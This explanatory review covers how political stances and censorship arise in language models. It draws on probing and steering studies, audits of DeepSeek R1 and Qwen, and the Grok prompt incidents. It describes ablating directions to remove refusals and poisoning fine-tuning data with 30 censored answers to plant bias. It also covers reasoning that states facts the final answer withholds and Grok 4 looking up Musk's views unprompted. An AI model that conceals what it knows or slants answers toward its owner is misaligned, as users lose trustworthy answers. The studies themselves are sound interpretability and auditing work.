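# Where Political Stances Sit in a Neural Network's Weights

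## What are the two accounts of a model's political stance?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to generate their replies. These models often favour one side of contested political questions, and they decline to answer on some subjects. Several studies have reported that widely used models lean left. Some models from Chinese companies repeat the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Tibet and Xinjiang, or refuse to discuss them.

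A stance is a consistent tendency to favour one side of a contested political or philosophical question, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether it is ever right to harm one person to save five. There are two accounts of where a model's stance comes from. According to the distributed account, many parts of the network together produce a stance, and later training changes how much each part contributes. According to the filter account, a separate mechanism detects the topic and blocks or replaces the answer the model would otherwise give.

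### One question, three possible causes

A chatbot asked whether the Chinese government was right to clear Tiananmen Square by force in 1989 might condemn the killings, defend the government, or reply that it cannot discuss the matter. Real models show a similar range. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese-language responses to politically sensitive questions, 32 from each model. Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, used the Communist Party's framing in 94% of its responses. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate in 88%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

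If the chatbot defends the government or declines to answer, the cause could be an external filter, which leaves the network itself unchanged. The filter could be a list of forbidden keywords, a second program that screens questions and answers, or a system prompt (a hidden instruction that the operator places before the conversation).

Training may instead have built a filter-like gate into the network. Words about Tiananmen would then set off an internal signal that diverts the output towards a refusal or a stock answer. Anyone who copied the network to another computer would copy the gate too.

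On the second account, the network has picked up a very large number of small tendencies from its training text and from later correction, such as which words tend to follow "the government", which sources sound authoritative, and how much order matters relative to liberty. Together, these tendencies produce the defence of the government, and there is no different underlying answer being intercepted.

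The two accounts disagree about whether that hidden answer exists. An external filter and a trained-in gate both presuppose an answer that the model would have given without them, so both belong to the filter account. A stance spread over the whole network has no such answer behind it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ways developers can censor a model: removing material from the training text, further training on chosen examples or on preferences, restrictive prompts, and external guard systems. Removing material fits neither account well, since a model that was never trained on the facts has no hidden answer.

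Frank gives the most developed version of the gate. In this version, the network detects a concept, a learned "routing" step connects that concept to a way of responding, and the network generates text accordingly. Routing is a function inferred from what happens when researchers interfere with the network, and Frank describes it as "not a localized architectural module." A gate is defined by what it does, so it may be as physically scattered as any stance.

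The distributed account is usually a working hypothesis. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) deleted a partisan signal from one layer of a model and found that some of its answers still had a partisan lean. One of the three explanations Tam offers is that the bias sits "throughout the model's weights", where an edit in one place cannot reach it. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more specific proposal, that some neurons are involved in political topics in general and others in single topics, and that further training on one topic adjusts both kinds, which shifts stances on unrelated topics.

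Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an early relative of this idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes their view of human values as many influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts and strengthened by past reward. The Alignment Forum's page on *Shard Theory* applies this view to artificial networks too, but it discusses values learned through reward, not the politics of language models.

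### The machinery

A network's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion. A network's activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a given input, and they change with every word. A stance that persists across conversations must be stored in the weights, unless the operator supplies it, but researchers mostly observe it in the activations.

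The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and passes the list through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads and feed-forward neurons make these additions. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the list for "would" in "Medicare for All would" comes to include information about Medicare. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron measures how well the current list matches the pattern in its input weights, and the better the match, the more it adds of the pattern in its output weights. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

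In pre-training, the network learns to predict a vast body of general text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then changes the weights further with a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good responses. In preference training, raters compare responses, and the model learns to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes how Meta carried out several rounds of preference training on Llama 3.1 using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate model to score the responses.

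Each of these stages adjusts the same weights. Meta did not reserve any weights for politics or refusals. If such a model has a gate, training formed it from the same heads and neurons that handle grammar and arithmetic.

### Recognising, knowing, imitating and leaning

Much of the evidence about political stances concerns something close to a stance but different from it.

A model's recognition of a political topic is the easiest part to find. Frank took 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched controls, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell them apart. The probe separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested, but so did probes trained to tell food from technology or to fit randomly shuffled labels, because 48 examples are very easy to separate in a space of thousands of dimensions. In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on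 five sensitive subjects and tested it on the sixth. It scored between 93.8% and 100% across eight models, while shuffled labels gave results near chance under cross-validation. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as a general category. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank treats as a model without political censorship, scored 99%.

A model's activations can also hold more information about party than its answers convey. Tam asked the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to name the party behind tweets from members of the U.S. Congress, and it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the same model's activations reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it correctly ranked a random pair of one Republican and one Democratic tweet about 94.5% of the time. Tam attributes part of the gap to tweets with no partisan content, which lower accuracy. They can't explain the whole gap, because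 the probe could only rank such tweets at random, which would lower its AUC too. All of this information is about the tweet's author and doesn't yet amount to a position of the model's own.

A model can know what each side says without saying it. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions about subjects sensitive in China, but in Chinese it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. A model's failure to answer is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Its knowledge also doesn't show which side it favours, since a model can give the full case for and against abortion rights and favour either side or neither.

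Imitation is easily mistaken for a political stance. When Tam gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. Given "The ACLU fights for...", it wrote as the civil-liberties organisation, in the first person plural. Its completions called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All a disaster. Each completion is partisan, but together they show no consistent side, because the model takes up whatever voice the opening words suggest. Attempts to give a model an ideology on purpose raise the same question of whether it has a stance or is only imitating one. *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, by Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, tests how far such attempts move models along a spectrum from progressive left to conservative right.

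A model's default leaning, which is its political stance in the strict sense, is the side it favours when nobody has asked it to play a part. This is hard to measure. Most studies that report a left-leaning tendency use forced choices, in which the model must agree or disagree with a statement. Tam instead gave the fine-tuned Llama model 84 unfinished sentences and found balanced text throughout, with arguments on both sides wherever the subject was political. Tam suggests that the reported lean may come from the format, because an agree-or-disagree question rules out a balanced answer. That is a fair point, but if a model's forced choices fall on the same side under many wordings, the format has exposed a consistent tendency. Open answers can hide such a tendency, as Tam's own remarks on framing imply, because a reply that leads with rights differs from one that leads with risks even when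 both list the same arguments. A lean that appears in both formats would be much better evidence than a lean in only one.

Refusals need similar care, because a model may decline a question for safety reasons without favouring any side. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate safety refusals from censorship by replacing loaded political prompts with a bland question about whether the model can answer questions on the topic. They counted a refusal of this question as censorship, since it contains nothing harmful. Frank paired each sensitive question with a parallel one from elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. A model that answers about Kent State but refuses about Tiananmen is treating the two governments differently, so its refusal bears on its stance.

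### Three meanings of "localised"

Papers on this subject often claim to have located a political bias, but "located" can refer to three different findings. A handful of neurons or attention heads may produce the stance, a probe may detect it at a single layer, or editing the activations at one place may change the model's answer.

A small invented network shows how these separate. Its residual stream contains one direction, *v*, that matters for the Tiananmen question. A positive score along *v* makes the model condemn the government and a negative score makes it defend the government. Each neuron *i* adds its output pattern *w*ᵢ to the stream in proportion to its activation *a*ᵢ, so the score is the sum

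*s* = *a*₁(*w*₁ · *v*) + *a*₂(*w*₂ · *v*) + ...

where *w* · *v* measures how far a neuron's output pattern points along *v*. Let 1,000 neurons contribute 0.002 each. The score is then 2, and a probe at one layer can read it. Someone who subtracts 4 along *v* at that layer turns the score into −2 and reverses the answer. Yet deleting any ten of the neurons only lowers the score to 1.98, and nothing visible happens. With output patterns of 4,096 numbers, about four million weights take part in writing this one direction. Fine-tuning that made every contribution a quarter larger would raise the score to 2.5 without creating any new part.

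In another network, a single neuron might contribute the whole 2. Deleting that neuron would distinguish the two designs, but the probe and the subtraction can't, because they would give the same results in both.

In a real model, the contributions to a political score also partly cancel out. Tam split the fine-tuned Llama model's average score on a Republican–Democratic direction into contributions from features, which are interpretable directions that an automatic method had extracted from the activations. On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the score towards the Republican end, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 pushed it the other way, by 0.191. Most of the 0.041 difference came from a feature for formal, numbered-list writing, which was more common in Republican tweets, so a score on a political direction can partly reflect style.

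Separating the three meanings resolves a seeming contradiction in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam concludes that partisan bias is "not a diffuse emergent property", but also allows that some of it may be spread through the weights. The signal can be read at any single layer from layer 14 to the end, where the probe's AUC stays above 0.92. It can also be partly changed at a single layer. Pushing the activations at layer 18 one way or the other made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for equitable coverage or with "a nightmare for taxpayers", but deleting the signal at that layer did not make the answers neutral. None of these results shows that only a few components produce the lean.

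People disagree about whether to expect concentration at all. *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that there is no reason to expect what a network learns from its training data to be concentrated in any one spot, in the weights or the activations. One reply accepts this for weights but not for activations. It argues that if many later computations depend on the same fact about the input, training would tend to favor one shared signal over many incomplete copies. Another reply objects that "one spot" depends on how one describes the network, because a mechanism spread across many neurons may be compact in a better description. The interpretability company Goodfire has found cases of this kind, in which a pair of components spread over several attention heads performs one identifiable function.

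Goodfire's method also gives a literal version of the claim that fine-tuning changes how much each part counts. It rewrites each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment by a Goodfire researcher who trained only the multipliers on such pieces, in a tiny model of 67 million weights, to destroy its ability to predict German. Rescaling 16 pieces worked, but most of them responded to foreign languages in general, and the model's ability to predict French, Spanish and Italian often collapsed as well. Rescaling the single piece specific to German worked with as few as four German tokens of training and left French and Spanish almost untouched, though Italian suffered. The experiment shows that reweighting can work with few parts, and that its side effects depend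 on how general those parts are. However, it tested languages rather than political positions, and a model this small is a weak guide to large ones.

### What each account leads one to expect

If the distributed account is right, a lean should show in tone and emphasis across many subjects, fine-tuning should shift it gradually, with some of the shift carrying over to subjects outside the training examples, and deleting a few components should make little difference. A gate should act more like a switch, responding to particular topics but not to closely parallel questions. Disabling it should release a different answer that the model could already give. These are only tendencies, since a gate can involve many weights and a broad lean can be easy to steer from one layer. A gate may also select a fluent partisan narrative instead of a refusal, and that narrative draws on thousands of weights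 and reads exactly like a stance. A single chatbot could both lean one way on taxes, healthcare and policing and have a gate only for Tiananmen, while also running behind its operator's keyword list.

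## Is the political behaviour in the weights, or added around them?

Copying a model's weights to another computer does not copy the operator's keyword list. If the weights are public, researchers can therefore run the model without the company's service and compare its answers to the same questions. They have done this most thoroughly with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that runs its own chatbot and releases the weights of its models, including V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). They found political restrictions in both the service and the weights.

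### How an external filter works

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025. They asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. DeepSeek's website was running V3 at the time.

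A filter on the prompt acts before the model writes anything. If a question fails the check, DeepSeek's server sends an error labelled "content filter" instead of a reply. The website doesn't show that a filter blocked the question, so users can't tell the block from a refusal that the model wrote. DeepSeek and three other services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" this way in both forms of Chinese. Their prompt filters blocked the same questions in all five runs, as a fixed rule would. Every question they blocked contained a keyword, or a combination of keywords, that triggered the filter on its own.

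An output filter lets the model start answering and scans the text as the server sends it to the browser in pieces. If the filter finds something objectionable, the server breaks off with the "content filter" label, and the website replaces any text already on the screen with an error message. The deleted words remain in the recorded traffic. When Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen service who leads China, the traffic contained a plain answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. Output filters were much less consistent than prompt filters. They blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 of those in all five runs, probably because the model words its answer differently each time.

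DeepSeek's service blocked 28 of the 80 questions at least once in English and 30 in each form of Chinese. About 62% of its 230 blocks came at the output stage, and the interrupted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. The filter account is true in these cases, since the model wrote an answer and the service withheld it. DeepSeek could also stop after a web search, when it had already sent the search results to the browser.

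The model processes a system prompt as part of its input, so the prompt changes the answer but not the weights. Because the prompt doesn't check or delete anything, the reply arrives complete, with no error code. The only traces are the prompt itself, if the operator publishes it, and a sudden change in behaviour when the operator edits it.

Some refusals in the traffic came from the models themselves, not from these filters. DeepSeek's model wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" 36 times, followed each time by a sentence about being a helpful and harmless assistant. One question that drew this reply was about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a famine. Across the services, a question that drew a refusal from the model did so in only about three runs out of five.

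### What remains without the service

R1 gives the same refusal, word for word, when it runs without DeepSeek's website. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the released weights in *R1dacted*, without DeepSeek's servers or filters. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored.

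R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored replies the reasoning was empty. Of these replies, 97.3% gave a stock statement praising China's position, such as that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, and the other 2.7% were plain refusals. Naseh and colleagues chose these questions because R1 censored them, so this set can't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions for 86 of them.

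They also translated the original questions and put the English versions to other models:

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, English | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

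R1's results show that its weights can produce censorship without an outside filter, but not how they do it. An empty reasoning section followed by a stock text looks like a gate learned in training, but it is only indirect evidence of the internal mechanism. The behaviour also depends on more than sensitive words. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 of the deleted articles, although a keyword list would probably have caught many of them.

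QwQ-32B gives the opposite result. When run locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, most of them about Tiananmen. It was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though Naseh and colleagues give no count. Most of the political behaviour that a visitor to that site would attribute to the model therefore came from the service.

The distilled models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on about 800,000 samples to pass on R1's reasoning ability. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites *R1dacted* as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to them, but rates below a third of one percent show very little transfer. Censorship can transfer easily through a small number of examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on them. The model then gave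 censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other sensitive Chinese topics, so DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained few censored answers.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence, because it may contain things that the answer omits. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such omissions in R1. They asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored and 20 topics unrelated to China. They sent these questions to DeepSeek's own servers through its API, so their results mix the effects of the weights with those of the service.

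The audit defines two types of censorship, which differ from those in *R1dacted*. Type 1 is a hard refusal, with neither reasoning nor an answer. It affected 12 topics (1.9%), of which four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. In Type 2, the reasoning addresses the topic, but the answer contains none of the words in the topic's name. This affected 72 topics (11.1%), mostly involving criticism of the government or calls for collective action. The 20 comparison topics produced neither type.

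The error message must come from the service, because a language model produces text and not server errors. The source of Type 2 is harder to identify. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some filter or constraint may intervene between the reasoning and the answer. They also assume that DeepSeek passes R1's reasoning to a base model, which then writes the answer. But the released version of R1 generates both the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text, with a marker between them, using the same weights throughout.

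A single set of weights can easily produce reasoning that doesn't match the answer. Each new word depends on everything before it, including the marker that ends the reasoning, and training can teach the network to write differently before and after that marker. Developers may reward reasoning for leading to correct results and answers for being acceptable to readers. QwQ-32B produced a mismatch with no service around it, so no separate program removed information from its answer. When it was asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, its reasoning included the facts that the military had moved in on June 3–4, 1989 and that many people had died. The reasoning then included a statement that the model couldn't discuss politically sensitive topics, and the answer was a refusal.

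The audit's second measurement has a similar weakness. To estimate what R1 "should" have answered, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to V3 as a new prompt and compared V3's reply with R1's answer. Words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in V3's reply. But V3 is a different model, and it was responding to R1's reasoning, not to the original question. It may have commented on that reasoning, which would explain why "suggestion", "improve" and "dimension" were also on the list of missing words. The missing words are therefore weak evidence that anything was suppressed.

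The audit also found far less censorship than *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* used the full R1 for its main results and found almost no censorship in the distilled models, contrary to Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that it had used distilled models with stricter moderation. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies define censorship. A fluent defence of the government that repeats the topic's name counts as censored in *R1dacted* but passes the audit's keyword test. The studies also worded their questions differently, and the audit ran the model at a setting that makes its word choices more random.

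### Changing the instructions and keeping the weights

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, shows how much a system prompt can do. For a few hours in May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change bypassed xAI's review process for prompts and that xAI reversed it.

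In early July xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025). On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages. In a statement reproduced by *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot that made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours and, according to xAI, was independent of the underlying language model.

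In something closer to an experiment, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The test isolates the effect of the prompt only if the model behind the API stayed the same. If it did, general instructions about media bias and political correctness moved answers on different subjects in opposite directions, which suggests that a prompt's effect depends heavily on what the weights already contain.

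A company can also use a prompt to correct behaviour that no prompt asked for, so a new prompt that reduces a behaviour doesn't show that an old one caused it. When Grok 4 came out that same month, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a political question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

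### What an outsider can check

Running the same weights on another host is the most informative check. A refusal came from the original service if it disappears on the new host, and from the weights if it persists on several unrelated hosts. The comparison needs the same version of the model, the same settings and many repetitions, because a single trial can easily miss a refusal that appears in three runs out of five. The new host may also add a filter of its own. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which avoided DeepSeek's servers but exposed the test to any filter Microsoft added.

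Removing or rewriting the system prompt tests whether the behaviour comes from the operator's instructions. Anyone who runs the weights can do this fully. The test is weaker through a company's API because filters may still operate, such as the one behind DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" error. Published prompts are not always complete. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the prompts xAI had published.

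Asking a model the same question in several languages can show that it has information it withholds in one of them, but not whether the restriction is in the weights or was added around them. The prompt filters at DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao (ByteDance's chatbot) stopped the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and a largely different set in English. R1's weights also produced a language gap, from 99.6% in Chinese to 61.2% in Farsi. Training text can create a gap even if nobody intends one. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on text that has already been censored by a state will tend to omit the views censors remove. According to Lantern's summary of their results, seven American models gave more neutral and less opinionated answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China,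 than to the same questions in Traditional Chinese.

An outsider can't move a closed model's weights to another host, so the most informative check is unavailable. Recorded traffic can prove that a filter exists but can't rule one out, because a server could check the whole answer before sending the first word. It could also send a stock refusal that looks like the model's own. Doubao's service came close to this. Its filter's refusals looked like normal replies, and only a separate notification distinguished them. Outsiders also can't confirm xAI's account of the July incident. The fault lasted 16 hours, which fits xAI's claim that the language model was not the cause, but only xAI could run the same model again without the faulty code.

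## Is there a left–right direction inside a model, and does it control its answers?

Anyone with a model's weights can observe its activations while it writes. Several research groups have searched the activations of open models for a direction that runs from liberal to conservative. They found one in models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba, and pushing the activations along it changes what the models write. But this direction may not represent the model's own stance, because most of the studies found it by asking a model to imitate partisans or by showing it their words. It may represent the stance of whoever the model is imitating or reading.

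### Reading, pushing and deleting

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Researchers feed the model many prompts whose correct label they know, such as a politician's place on a political scale, and record the activations *x* for each prompt. The probe multiplies each number in *x* by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction *θ* · *x*. Ridge regression, a common way to train a probe, picks the weights *θ* that make this total as small as possible:

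(*y*₁ − *θ* · *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *θ* · *x*₂)² + ... + *λ*|*θ*|²

Each squared bracket is the prediction error for one prompt with label *y*. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses *λ* to make the penalty heavier or lighter. The solution is

*θ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* is a table with one row of activations per prompt, *y* is the list of labels, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If there is only one activation per prompt, this is ordinary division. Two prompts with activations 2 and −2 and labels 1 and −1 give *θ* = 4/(8 + *λ*), which is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when *λ* is 8. The penalty matters because a model has thousands of activations, and a probe without it easily fits accidents of the sample. The finished weights define a line through activation space, and this line is the "direction".

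A probe only reads the activations. To learn whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers change the activations while the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever the activations already contain along it:

steering: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *α* sets how far and which way to push.

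Suppose there are only three activations, *h* = (2, 1, 3), and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score along *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Steering *h* with *α* = −4 instead gives (−0.4, −2.2, 3), whose score is −2. The third activation stays at 3 in both cases because the third entry of *v* is 0, so any political information it carries remains.

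A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If Democratic text typically scored 1 and Republican text 3, neutral text would score about 2, and ablation would move it to 0, past the typical Democratic score. Some researchers also use "ablation" for a stronger intervention. Frank subtracts between 2 and 20 times the score, and any multiple above 1 reverses the score rather than removing it. Subtracting twice a score of 2 leaves −2, and subtracting eight times that score leaves −14. Frank reports that refusals disappeared in one Qwen model at a multiple of 8, so that result comes from a strong push in the opposite direction.

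### A direction that predicts how lawmakers vote

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a left–right direction in three chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about seven billion weights. They labeled lawmakers from the 116th Congress (2019–2021) with DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes. The main dimension of these scores runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For each of 552 lawmakers (including the president), they asked the model to generate a statement by that person. They began the answer with "In 2019," and the lawmaker's name, then recorded the activations at the point where the statement would start.

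They trained a separate ridge probe on each attention head. Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 probes. They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and used it to predict the scores of the other half. The best probe in each model put the unseen lawmakers in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, where 1 would be a perfect order.

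Party membership accounts for much of this. The two parties were almost equal in size in that Congress, and they hardly overlap on the DW-NOMINATE scale. A probe that sorted lawmakers perfectly by party but ordered them at random within each party would reach a correlation of about 0.75. Reaching 0.85 requires the order within each party to correlate with the true order at about 0.4. The heads therefore carry some information about how moderate or radical lawmakers are, but they mostly separate Democrats from Republicans.

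Many heads contain the same information. Llama's tenth-best head scored 0.837, close behind the best. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads, the correlation rose to 0.870, and when they averaged 512 heads, half of the model's heads, it was still 0.848. An easily read direction therefore doesn't show that the model has a small political component.

Several checks suggest that the probes found a real pattern. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, slightly better in Vicuna and slightly worse in Mistral. The researchers also replaced each score with a wave-shaped function of itself, which destroys the liberal-to-conservative order. The best heads still reached a correlation of about 0.55, probably because members of the same party have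 similar scores, which remain similar after the change.

Since the prompts contained little more than a name, the models might have memorised facts about each lawmaker. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. They asked the models for a statement from each outlet and compared the probes' predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels score outlets from left to right. The correlations were 0.798 in Llama, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. News outlets have no voting records, so memorised records can't explain these results. The probes transferred less well to 411 political parties worldwide, where the correlation in Llama was 0.531. It was around 0.9 in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, but negative in some other countries. The direction seems to follow the left–right divide of the English-speaking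 democracies.

### What happens when researchers push

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the probes' directions to between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads at every token while the models wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the slant of each text on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people of mixed politics on a sample of 21 texts. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. It couldn't be made much stronger because fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent beyond a strength of 30.

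When researchers steered Llama towards the conservative end, it affirmed that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, then wrote that marriage should be "defined as being between a man and a woman". Llama supported the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law newer than its training text, whichever way they steered it, but its reasons changed. It mentioned the climate crisis and marginalised communities when steered left, and national security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

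The effect also depended on which layers were pushed. In Llama, pushing heads in layers 1 to 21 moved the slant (a correlation of 0.540), but pushing heads in layers 22 to 32 had no effect (−0.022). Yet some of those late heads predict ideology very well, including one in layer 26 with a correlation of 0.84. A probe can therefore read ideology from activations even where changing them doesn't affect the answer. The answer may already be determined by that depth and carried forward in other directions.

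Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, pushed many more heads at once, 256 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction for each head was the difference between its average activations on liberal and on conservative English texts. They then gave the model the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The answers moved towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings of the instructions that they tried. The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that these languages share part of the political representation.

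The intervention made many answers unusable in some of these languages. At a strength of 25, the average count of unusable answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8 when Gurgurov and colleagues pushed left, and in Romanian it rose from 2.9 to 25.6 when they pushed right. In English it stayed below 2. They conclude that certain heads have a disproportionate influence on political perspective, but they intervened on a quarter of all the heads, so their result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

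### Tweets and a single layer

Tam looked for the direction in the residual stream, where the contributions of all heads and neurons add up. She used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, each labeled with its author's party. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained probe reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in the stricter cross-validated version. A simpler direction, from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, reached only 0.715.

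Contrary to Tam's interpretation, this gap doesn't imply that partisanship has several dimensions, because the probe also uses a single direction. The difference of means gives weight to every feature on which the parties differ on average, even if tweets from the same party vary widely on it, whereas a trained probe can give such noisy features less weight. Although the probe's direction is better for reading partisanship, it may be worse for steering the model. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference of means partly because earlier research had found that it steers more effectively than a probe's weights.

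Tam pushed at layer 18 because the signal is stable there and 14 more layers can still act on the change. She tested 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues and describes the results as "systematic and predictable", but she doesn't give a success rate. The five sentences she displays had these completions, shortened here:

| Opening words | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
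| Medicare for All would | give every American coverage, more equitably | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | be a step back for patient care |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | bring workers long-term benefits | cost the average family about $1,200 a year | help low-income workers but risk some jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless" | raise costs for people with existing illnesses | lead to a public health crisis |
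| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy | "a power grab by Trump", though 13 seats would be constitutional | "a disaster for American democracy" |
| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing and the working class | "the radical left" | Vermont in the Senate |

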